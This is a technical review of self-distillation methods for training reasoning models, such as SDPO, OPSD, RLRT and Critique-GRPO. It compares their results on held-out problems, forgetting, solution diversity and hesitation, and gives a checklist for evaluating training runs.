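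A comparison at step 80 favors SDPO on the Qwen3 models, because SDPO had almost stopped improving by then while GRPO was still improving. GRPO overtook SDPO on the trained problems after about 160 steps. With Olmo, SDPO kept its lead on those problems until the end of training.

GRPO was already ahead on unseen problems at step 80, and more training changed the ranking only on trained problems. The trade-off was clearest with Olmo, where SDPO at step 80 led GRPO by 13.2 points on training tests but trailed it by 7.5 on unseen problems. The gradient measurements described earlier are consistent with this, although they cover only the first update.

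### Gains that do reach new problems

In one experiment, however, the gains did carry over to new problems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on a separate collection of coding problems and used LiveCodeBench v6 only for evaluation. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.1% after 20 steps of SDPO with a frozen self-teacher, while GRPO left it at 46.8%.

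SDPO can thus raise scores on unseen coding problems, but the gains may have little to do with learning to program. In the same study, SDPO training on tool calls raised LiveCodeBench accuracy to 58.5%, almost as much as training on code did. Training on science questions raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 32.7% to 55.6%. Such broad gains suggest that training changed how the model answers, perhaps by teaching it to finish sooner. Answers during training were limited to 14,336 tokens, and if the evaluation used a similar limit, shorter reasoning would let the model complete more of its answers.

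GRPO's flat score is also hard to interpret. Its learning rate was a tenth of SDPO's and its batches contained 8 problems instead of 32, so 20 steps may have been too few.

Adhinarta and colleagues found a related effect in mathematics, where OPSD did improve results on unseen competition problems. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and OPSD's self-teacher used the reasoning mode while the student did not. To find out what the student was learning from, they changed the solution in the self-teacher's prompt. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy when answering directly was:

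| Self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher in reasoning mode | Self-teacher answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model scored 19.3%. Almost all the improvement came from the self-teacher's mode, which trained the student to reason at length even when asked not to. At the other three model sizes, a solution to the wrong problem also worked about as well as a solution to the right problem. Attributing a gain on new problems to the feedback therefore requires a control.

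### Fewer different solutions

Qwen3-14B also wrote less varied programs after 200 steps of SDPO than after 200 steps of GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues sampled eight programs per training problem and counted the distinct syntax trees, which ignore spacing and comments.

They take the reduced variety as a sign of memorisation. It is weak evidence on its own, because a model that has mastered an easy problem may also write the same short program every time. But a model that had memorised one program per problem should show all three patterns they found: less variety, success on unseen tests and no gain on unseen problems.

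Average accuracy can hide this loss, so it helps to also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Robert and Qader cite measurements on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model lost some of the alternative approaches that used to solve harder problems.

The same model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO, even though it solved problems in fewer distinct ways. A model can vary its wording and still use the same method every time, so the entropy figures from the earlier prompt comparison do not show whether SDPO preserved a variety of solutions.

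*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the loss. When the self-teacher is given a sampled correct attempt as a demonstration, the ideal student adds probability to answers that the demonstration makes more likely. A common method appears in more demonstrations, so it should gain most often. The analysis leaves out error messages and other execution feedback, which might affect the student differently. It also assumes that the demonstrations come from the original model, whereas SDPO draws them from the current one.

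### Losses in other subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues next repeated the science and tool-use experiments, where the original evaluation already used held-out questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time for 200 steps, then tested it on all five:

| Trained on | SDPO, same domain | GRPO, same domain | SDPO, change in other four | GRPO, change in other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
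| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Average accuracy in the trained domain rose from 49.6% before training to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But every science run with SDPO lost accuracy outside its trained domain. After training on biology, for example, the model's physics score fell from 59.2% to 37.8%, even though both domains use the same multiple-choice format. Training on tool use with SDPO did not lower accuracy in the other domains, but it lowered tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to 53.5%.

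The difference in learning rates is a serious weakness in this comparison. SDPO used 0.00001 and GRPO a tenth of that, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. Both used the AdamW optimiser, with which the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move at each step, so some of SDPO's losses may come from larger steps. This can't explain the LiveCodeBench result, because SDPO used the lower rate there.

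Training for too long may be another cause. When SDPO was run on other domains, accuracy in materials science, physics and tool use peaked early, then declined steadily. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports the same pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where SDPO's chemistry accuracy fell from a peak of 40.5% to 28.6%. An earlier checkpoint would have kept more of the model's general ability, but developers would need to test the model on other subjects to know when to stop training.

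The damage seems to depend on how similar the other task is to the training task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance mostly improved on very similar and very different tasks, and declined most on those in between. Accuracy on GPQA fell after SDPO training on any of the four domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the in-between tasks are close enough for training to change the model's answers, but too different to benefit. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues give a possible mechanism for mathematics. A self-teacher with rich information rarely expresses doubt, so the student learns to stop expressing uncertainty too. This speeds up learning on familiar problems, but unfamiliar ones may require doubt and the checking that follows it.

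### Does self-distillation forget less?

These losses seem to contradict an earlier claim. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reported that a model could learn several skills in turn with little forgetting. Their method, SDFT, shares the basic mechanism of SDPO, and the two papers have authors in common. Wang and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained a model with SDPO on a series of tasks. The experiments differ in several ways:

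| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chemistry questions, tool use, medical questions | Mathematics, science, tool use, coding |
| Self-teacher sees | An expert demonstration from a dataset | SDPO's usual information, including the model's own successes |
| Compared with | Mainly supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |

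Shenfeld and colleagues showed that SDFT forgets much less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the expert's text, but they did not compare it with GRPO. They described SDFT as a complement to reinforcement learning for cases where no reward exists, and acknowledged that it still caused some loss of earlier abilities.

The self-teacher was also unusually good. On tool use, the untrained model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The self-teacher's predictions stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning. Unlike the models in the variety studies, SDFT's student improved on pass@k for every k tested, up to 128. Expert demonstrations may help because they can include methods that the model would rarely sample.

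In Wang and colleagues' sequence, SDPO with a frozen self-teacher scored 56.4% in mathematics after the first stage, against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the fourth stage, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way toward the student at each update, the model collapsed after the third stage. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category. However, as in the cross-domain comparison, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, so the experiment can't show how much of the forgetting comes from the distillation loss.

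#### Why the training text is not enough

Training a model on its own attempts (on-policy data) is usually said to limit forgetting. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on this data tends to find one close to the original, which should preserve more of the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues object that SDPO also uses on-policy data but has a different training target.

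In the earlier example with two correct programs, the self-teacher's pass rate was 61%, against the student's 50%, but it strongly favoured the sorting program and almost ruled out the dictionary program that the student preferred. Of all policies with a 61% pass rate, the one closest to the student keeps the two programs in their original ratio of one to nine, with probabilities of about 0.06 for sorting and 0.55 for the dictionary. Its KL divergence from the student is 0.02, while the self-teacher's is 1.36, so copying the self-teacher changes the student much more than the higher pass rate requires.

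Wang and colleagues derive the size of this extra change for the general case. It is zero only if the self-teacher preserves the relative probabilities among the successful answers and among the failed ones. The proof compares SDPO's target with an ideal policy, which GRPO may not reach either. Their conclusion about forgetting also relies on the assumption that forgetting increases with the size of the change.

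Other results suggest that neither approach always preserves performance on new problems. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) used separate teachers trained with reinforcement learning for particular domains. Outside their training distribution, these teachers scored an average of 11.4 points below the original model. On-policy distillation reduced this loss to 8.6 points in students that matched the teachers almost perfectly within the distribution.

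In Hübotter and colleagues' own test, average scores on unrelated benchmarks fell slightly less with SDPO than with GRPO after one coding run, which lasted 80 steps and used the lower learning rate. None of these papers ran a fair test of continual learning, which would involve training a model with each method on several tasks in turn and comparing how much each model forgets at equal accuracy on the new tasks.

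In an April talk, *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) repeated the claim of better performance without forgetting, again comparing self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning. The talk came before both critiques, and SDPO's authors do not appear to have replied publicly to either.

### A checklist for evaluating a run

1. Split the data by problem before training, and remove near-duplicates across the split. Use enough held-out problems that one or two of them can't decide the result.
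2. Report accuracy separately for training tests, unseen tests of trained problems, and unseen problems. Include the untrained model's score on each.
3. Continue until both methods level off, and publish the full curves. If you select the best checkpoint, use a validation set that is separate from the final test.
4. Tune the learning rate for each method. Compare forgetting at similar accuracy on the new task, since a method that has barely changed the model will naturally forget little.
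5. Measure pass@k for several values of k, and count distinct correct solutions on both trained and unseen problems. Don't use token entropy as a substitute.
6. Test neighbouring subjects as well as distant ones, and repeat the tests during training. For training in stages, retest every earlier task after each stage.
7. Run a control with the feedback removed and another with feedback from a different problem. If either improves the model as much as the real feedback does, look for another cause, such as longer reasoning or answers that finish within the token limit.

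## Signs of failure and proposed repairs

Results on held-out problems can show that a run has gone wrong, but not why. Most known faults are in the self-teacher's probabilities, and whoever is training the model can look for signs of them during the run.

### The student stops hesitating

A model working on a hard problem often writes "Wait" or "Hmm" before rechecking a doubtful step. A self-teacher with a solution in its prompt rarely does this, and the student can stop doing it too.

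Kim and colleagues measured how much a solution changes the way a model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, and 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
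| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in its prompt | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model used about 14 words of doubt per thousand tokens without help and fewer than 5 when given the full solution, a larger drop than shorter answers alone would produce.

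This confident style harms a model that can't see the solution. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in its prompt, the score fell to 20.2%.

SDPO had a similar effect on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of about 14,000 varied problems. GRPO raised the model's AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions cut it by about 40%. Removing the reasoning from those solutions made the drop smaller but still left the model below its original score.

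Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing words cause the drop in accuracy by changing GRPO so that each of the ten words got an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. Suppressing expressions of doubt can therefore lower accuracy by itself, but the test doesn't show how much of SDPO's drop this explains.

#### Separating the solution from the distillation

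Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, checked whether the solution or the distillation was to blame. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode with different teachers and averaged its accuracy on three mathematics competitions:

| Teacher | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% | 3.79 |
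| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, with the solution | 30.8% | not reported |

The larger teacher stopped helping once it was given the solution. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the word "but" had a log-ratio of −12.7, meaning it was about 330,000 times less likely under the teacher with the solution than under the student. The advantage for that one token would outweigh hundreds of small corrections elsewhere.

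Kaur and colleagues found that OPSD lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five reasoning models they tried. The loss depended on how many tokens the models could write. With a limit of about 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 or more, they only matched the originals or fell behind, because they no longer made good use of the extra tokens. A test with a short limit can therefore make this fault look like an improvement.

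#### When shorter answers are better

Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO's short answers as more efficient reasoning, and their results support this on the tasks they tested. Kim and colleagues point out that those tasks were narrow. The 2,400 chemistry questions covered only six types of problem, and the coding runs all used the same 131 problems.

They then varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512, using Qwen3-8B in direct-answer mode. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to keep its training score below GRPO's. On unseen competition problems, SDPO reduced accuracy most when it had the fewest training problems, but even training on the full collection left the model less accurate than it was originally.

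The claim of efficiency thus holds where the same few methods recur and the model can learn which one to apply, but not on varied mathematics, where the model has to notice that its chosen method isn't working. Self-distillation also does less harm to models that already answer briefly. Kaur and colleagues counted the positions where no token had a probability of 25% or more, treating these as points where the reasoning could branch. Giving the solution to a Qwen3-4B model in reasoning mode lowered the median share of such positions from 8.3% to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model of the same size, the share stayed near 6%.

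#### Keeping the doubt

Putting less in the self-teacher's prompt can limit the damage. Kaur and colleagues found that giving the self-teacher only the final answer harmed long reasoning less than giving it a full solution, though it also produced smaller gains at short lengths. Cursor's short hints follow the same principle.

Another option is to leave the affected tokens out of the loss. According to Kaur and colleagues, recent versions of OPSD switch off the teacher's signal on words that express deliberation. This protects the obvious words, but a change of approach can also begin with an ordinary word or a mathematical symbol.

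Freezing the self-teacher also helps. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics runs, a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, as in SDPO's science and tool-use experiments, shortened answers further and hurt performance more than a frozen one. As the student expresses less doubt, so does the updated teacher, which then trains the student to express even less.

Purified OPSD changes the target. Some tokens become likely because the solution contains them, and would be likely even if the prompt omitted the problem. Purified OPSD estimates this effect with a copy of the model that is given only the solution, then discounts the effect. It also keeps the target close to what the original model predicts from the problem alone. The method needs three scoring passes with frozen weights.

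Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared the purified version of OPSD with the standard one on Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. After 100 steps, the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models on competition mathematics, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. On coding with Qwen3-4B, the purified version scored higher than standard OPSD by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 6.6 points on CodeContests.

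In those coding runs, standard OPSD failed in the opposite way, with a growing share of answers reaching the token limit before finishing. A trainer should therefore watch for changes in either direction. Useful measures are average length, words of doubt per thousand tokens and the share of unfinished answers, all on held-out problems with the full token limit.

### The self-teacher favours the solution in its prompt

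Re-scoring helps only if the self-teacher penalizes real mistakes, but a self-teacher can instead penalize any departure from the solution in its prompt. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) found this in OPSD, according to the summary in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*. The teacher's scores reflected similarity to the solution more than correctness, much of its signal fell on punctuation and common words, and its average loss was about the same for correct and incorrect attempts.

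Qiu and Agarwal tested separately whether a teacher could use a solution and whether it could spot an error. For each of three Qwen3 models, they cut off 50 failed attempts just after a verified mistake and had the teacher continue from there. The teacher recovered in 49% to 66% of cases without the solution and in 75% to 89% with it.

They then asked the teacher to judge whether partial attempts were correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. The two larger models did worse with the solution than without it. Some of the misses were replies the grading software couldn't read, which made up 3% to 21% of the total. Even so, the teacher evidently often recovered by following the solution, without identifying the error.

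Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher's probabilities reflect errors that it can't identify explicitly. In most settings, the probabilities showed about as much disagreement with incorrect attempts as with correct ones.

#### A check to run before training

The earlier comparison of average token scores suggests a practical test. Before training, make the same comparison on a batch of attempts with known results. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* reports what happened after training in both of its settings:

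| Task and model | Correct attempt scored higher | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3-8B answering directly | 92.4% | SDPO raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% |
| AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b | 50.5% | GRPO reached 64.2%; five versions with token scores reached 24.2% to 33.9% |

The scores were no better than chance in mathematics, and adding them to GRPO lowered performance by 30 to 40 points. A separate model given the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the prompts contained useful information, but the token probabilities did not reflect it. In biology, the self-teacher had the right option, so a single token could show whether the attempt was correct, but a long derivation has no such token.

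A score near 50% is a good reason to use GRPO alone until someone finds a better prompt for the self-teacher. But two settings are too few to establish a threshold, and an average can hide useful scores at individual tokens.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a finer check. It tested 16 kinds of extra information on three agent tasks and measured how strongly the teacher's disagreement concentrated on the steps where an attempt went wrong. Choosing information by this measure worked better than choosing at random, while choosing by total disagreement sometimes favoured misleading information.

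#### Students that cite a solution they cannot see

Training can also make a student write as if the solution were in its own prompt. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, a student trained with OPSD abandoned its calculation because "the reference solution says" something else, although it had no reference solution. Mentions of a solution it couldn't see became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found students writing about "the given solution" in the same way.

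*Self-Distilled RLVR* traces the problem to a part of the loss that no student can remove. When the loss is forward KL, it splits into two terms:

loss = KL( average self-teacher ‖ student ) + I( next token ; hidden solution )

The average runs over all the solutions the prompt might contain. The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much the self-teacher's prediction depends on the particular solution. In the earlier case, the self-teacher gives `<` a probability of 0.99 with one error message and 0.50 with another. The best student gives it 0.745, and the loss still can't fall below 0.19.

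The mutual information doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it adds nothing to the average update, but it does add variation to the update from each example. *Self-Distilled RLVR* argues that this variation dominates once the student is close to the average teacher, and pushes the model to guess the hidden solution from the problem.

A simpler explanation for the stray phrases is that every self-teacher prompt contains a solution, which makes a phrase such as "the reference solution" more likely under all of them. Even a student that matched the average teacher perfectly would learn to use such phrases.

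Either way, a text search finds the phrases easily. The loss is a less reliable sign. With a frozen teacher, it can level off while accuracy is still changing, as it did in these runs. With a moving teacher, it may fall because, as *I-SDPO* notes, student and teacher can come to agree when the teacher inherits the student's errors.

### OPSD can work without the solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced OPSD, based on the idea that a model can learn from a solution much as a student learns by reviewing worked answers.

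The teacher's other advantage was its reasoning mode, and Qwen3-8B improved more without the solution. Across four model sizes, Adhinarta and colleagues found that turning on the teacher's reasoning mode raised the student's direct-answer scores by 7.6 to 28.9 points. Swapping in another problem's solution changed the scores by about two points at most.

The students' answers showed signs of the teacher's mode. In the most affected model, about 70% of direct answers contained a marker that ends a reasoning section, even though no such section was open. Plain supervised fine-tuning was better than OPSD at bringing out long reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 50.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 44.6% with the best version of OPSD.

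Qiu and Agarwal found a similar result when they compared teachers with and without the solution on models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After 100 steps, the students of the teacher without the solution were ahead by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points respectively, although the smallest lead could be due to chance. At step 20, the students of the teacher with the solution had still been slightly ahead. The suppressed hesitation may explain this reversal, because the student gains by learning to reason at length, and a teacher that knows the answer demonstrates this poorly.

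*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) gave the teacher a worked example from another problem and told it not to treat the example as a hint. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* reports that this setup kept much of OPSD's gain, even when the example contained deliberate errors.

The solution is sometimes useful, however. When the teacher has the same weights and mode as the student, it adds nothing without a solution, so any improvement depends on the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found gains of 2.8 to 7.4 points on the training problems in this setting, and Purified OPSD's gains on held-out mathematics came from the same setting.

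SDPO also works this way, so the swapped-solution results apply less directly to it. Its student and self-teacher use the same mode, so there is no reasoning mode to pass on. Adding test output to SDPO's prompt also raised accuracy on the training problems by several points. But an unrelated solution could still make the self-teacher more concise and confident, and the student could learn that style without learning anything about its own errors. The swapped-solution tests covered only OPSD, so they can't show how much of SDPO's effect comes from style.

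### Training collapses on base models

In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k. Both are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. SDPO collapsed early on both models, as did the sample-routing method, which divides attempts between GRPO and SDPO. GRPO improved both models on the same problems.

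A likely reason is that SDPO requires the model to treat text in its prompt as a correction and apply it to an attempt at the same problem, which a base model has barely learned to do. If the model can't do this, the self-teacher's probabilities reflect little more than the change of prompt, and the moving average feeds the resulting errors back into the teacher. This explanation would also fit SDPO's weak results with small models.

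The simplest precaution is to have the base model write new answers with the extra information in its prompt. If these are hardly better than its unaided answers, the model has little to learn from the self-teacher. During training, a sudden change in answer length or entropy is a reason to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Letting the test result set the direction

The faults above do most damage when the self-teacher decides whether a token should become more or less likely. As noted earlier, *Self-Distilled RLVR* leaves that decision to the test result and uses the self-teacher only for the size of the change. It does so by multiplying GRPO's advantage by a weight:

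weight = ( self-teacher's probability / student's probability )^s

Here s is +1 if the attempt's advantage is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weight is always positive, so it never changes the direction of the update. Tokens that the self-teacher favours get more credit in a passing attempt and less blame in a failed one.

*Rebellious Student* turns this ratio upside down. Its method, RLRT, gives extra credit in passing attempts to tokens that the self-teacher considered less likely than the student did. The reasoning is that the student made its own choice there and still succeeded. The advantage becomes

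advantage × [ (1 − λ) + λ × clip( student's probability / self-teacher's probability ) ]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect, and clip limits the ratio to a fixed range around 1. Failed attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

Two tokens show how the methods differ. One is the faulty `+` from the earlier program. The other is an invented "wait" in a passing attempt, with a probability of 0.30 for the student and 0.10 for the self-teacher. Two of eight attempts pass, λ is 1, and the clipped range runs from 0 to 2:

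| Token | GRPO | *Self-Distilled RLVR* | RLRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` in a failed attempt | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| "wait" in a passing attempt | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1.50 |

*Self-Distilled RLVR* concentrates the blame on the faulty token, as intended. But it also cuts the credit for the token "wait" to a third in a successful attempt, and would triple that token's blame in a failed one. It can't penalise hesitation in a successful attempt, but it still favours less hesitation.

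#### How the methods compare

*Self-Distilled RLVR* reports that its method raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score on five tests of reasoning about images and text by 4.69 points. After 200 training steps, the model already scored higher than it did after 400 steps of GRPO.

The method did less well on mathematics. *Rebellious Student* compared the methods on six competition and textbook tests, which average out as follows:

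| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.8% | 27.7% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| SDPO | collapsed | collapsed | 39.5% |
| Sample routing | collapsed | collapsed | 27.9% |
| *Self-Distilled RLVR* | 28.8% | 33.2% | 67.8% |
| RLRT | 37.4% | 39.4% | 72.0% |

Tying the direction of each update to the test result prevented the collapse, but the self-teacher's weighting still left *Self-Distilled RLVR* two to three points below GRPO. Sample routing still lets the self-teacher set the direction in failed attempts. It had worked well on science and tool use, but it left Qwen3-8B worse than before training.

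RLRT beat GRPO on all three models, by 5.7, 4.2 and 1.6 points. The results on the base models are stronger evidence than those on Qwen3-8B, which already has a reasoning mode. Adhinarta and colleagues measured 75.6% on AIME 2024 in that mode without further training. RLRT raised the model's direct answers to 70.6%, so much of the improvement, like GRPO's, may come from recovering an ability the model already had. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different token limits.

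*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that this happened when Qwen3-4B was trained to move away from an informed teacher. The model switched into its reasoning mode but did no better than that mode normally does. Its answers then grew past the token limit, and training collapsed. The paper also reports gains on models that were already reasoning, so a change of mode can't be the whole explanation.

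RLRT needs to be restricted to passing attempts for a similar reason. When *Rebellious Student* also applied the reversed weights to failed attempts, length and entropy grew without limit and training collapsed around step 40.

#### Why reversing the teacher can help

RLRT should not work with the ideal self-teacher described earlier, which makes a token less likely only if the token lowers the chance of success. Suppose attempts from some position succeed 40% of the time on average, but only 20% after a particular token. RLRT's ratio for that token would be 2. The token would get double credit for each success but succeed half as often, so its total credit would equal the average. At full strength and without clipping, the model would learn nothing from successes about which token to choose.

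RLRT's gains therefore suggest that real self-teachers are far from ideal in mathematics and penalize many helpful tokens. This fits the finding in *Rebellious Student* that the student's own choices included "wait", "another" and "consider", while the self-teacher preferred "conclude", "correct" and "final".

The self-teacher may still be good at finding the places that matter. *Rebellious Student* inserted "Wait, let me reconsider." into attempts by the untrained Qwen3-8B and had the model continue. On hard problems, inserting it where the self-teacher and the model disagreed most turned wrong answers into right ones twice as often as inserting it at a random point. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw no benefit from substituting the self-teacher's preferred token at such a point. These results support using the disagreement to decide where to make large changes, but not to decide the direction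 of those changes.

#### Contrasting a good hint with a bad one

*RLCSD* (2026) tries to remove the effects of style from the signal. It scores each token under a helpful hint and again under an unhelpful one, then uses the difference:

score = log( probability with the helpful hint ) − log( probability with the unhelpful hint )

If both hints lower the probability of "wait" from 0.30 to 0.10, the difference between them is zero and the word is not penalized. The hints can come from the model's own attempts, but *RLCSD* warns against using an attempt as a hint for itself. When correct attempts were used this way, the share of tokens to which the teacher assigned near-certain probability rose by about 30%.

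Adhinarta and colleagues class *RLCSD* with the methods that keep GRPO and use the teacher only to reweight its advantages. Using a contrast doesn't by itself limit the teacher to reweighting. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* used the same kind of contrast in its five unsuccessful mathematics runs, but added it to the advantage. In three of those runs, the added term could reach 0.5 in either direction. If two of eight attempts pass, a failed attempt in that study has an outcome advantage of −0.29, which the self-teacher's term could raise to +0.21.

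Those runs also took their hints from another model's explanations, so they do not directly test *RLCSD*. They do show that even when the formula includes the test result, a token score no better than chance can overwhelm it unless the method also prevents the score from changing the sign.

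## Critique-based training: rewriting failed attempts and learning from the rewrites

Nothing in SDPO's loss corrects a self-teacher whose token scores are wrong. In critique-based training, a program or a judge scores each refinement, or rewritten answer, before the model learns from it. The methods share a basic procedure:

1. Sample a group of attempts at a problem and check each one.
2. Obtain critiques of the failed attempts from a template, a test program or another language model.
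3. Put the problem, the failures and the critiques in a prompt, and have the model write refinements.
4. Check the refinements.
5. Train the model to produce the successful ones from the problem alone.

The last step is the hard one, because the model wrote each refinement with help that it won't have in ordinary use.

### What a critique has to contain

Critique-GRPO first appeared in 2025. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began the conference version, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, by testing whether critiques could help a model that had stopped improving. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy levelled off after about 120 steps, and using 32,000 questions made almost no difference. The best version of the model still failed 29% of the training questions on all four attempts.

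They then had the model rewrite these failures with three kinds of critique:

- **Indicative:** a fixed sentence stating that the solution is incorrect.
- **Indicative with the answer:** the same sentence plus the correct final answer.
- **Step-by-step:** a review by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that goes through the attempt, explains the errors and ends with a verdict.

| Critique | Refinements that were correct | Questions with at least one correct refinement |
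|---|---|---|
| Indicative | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Indicative with the answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step | 36.5% | 55.4% |

GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the failed attempts, but each question had four failed attempts, so 95% of the questions had at least one usable critique. Qwen3-8B, which failed far fewer questions, benefited less. Step-by-step critiques led to a correct refinement for 20% of its unsolved questions, compared with 9% and 11% for the other two kinds of critique.

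The final answer alone did not help Qwen2.5, so the explanation must have mattered. But the step-by-step critique printed as an example explains the errors, outlines a correct approach, and states the answer. The test therefore can't separate the value of locating a mistake from the value of reading another model's sketch of the solution. It also has no control in which the model simply tries four more times, so the 7% for a bare "incorrect" may come entirely from the extra attempts.

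Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that locating the error helps a lot. Suppose a problem has one correct five-step solution, with ten options at each step. A learner that receives only "pass" or "fail" may have to try all 100,000 (10^5) combinations. If the critique identifies the first wrong step, about 50 tries (5 × 10) are enough, and if it also supplies the correct step, about five are. The calculation assumes that the critic is never wrong.

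### Critique-GRPO

In training, the model writes seven attempts at each problem. If all seven fail, it rewrites each of them using that attempt's critique. One refinement then joins the group, a correct one if there is any and a random one otherwise. (The main text describes this rule, but the pseudocode in the appendix rewrites attempts even when the group contains a success.) All eight answers share a baseline:

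advantage = reward of the answer − mean reward of the eight answers

A correct refinement therefore gets a positive advantage, and the seven failures, which would have produced no update under GRPO, each get a small negative one. If every refinement fails too, all eight advantages are zero.

Critique-GRPO also changes how strongly each token in the refinement affects the update. GRPO normally multiplies a token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. For refinements, Critique-GRPO replaces this ratio with

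f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

where p is the token's current probability given the problem alone. The size of the update depends on how fast f changes with log p, which is 0.1 · p / (p + 0.1)²:

| Token's probability given the problem alone | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the update | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The weight peaks at a probability of 0.1, so training concentrates on tokens that the model is unlikely to write but plausibly could. Tokens it would almost never write have little effect, even when they appear in a correct refinement.

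#### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the trained models on five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge. They compared the method with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that omits the divisions by standard deviation and answer length:

| Average accuracy on eight tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
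| Critique-GRPO, indicative | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, indicative with the answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Two small tests, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and AIME 2024 (30 questions), account for more than four fifths of the 4.4-point lead over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5 and about two thirds of the lead on Qwen3-8B. Gains on the other six tests are smaller and less consistent.

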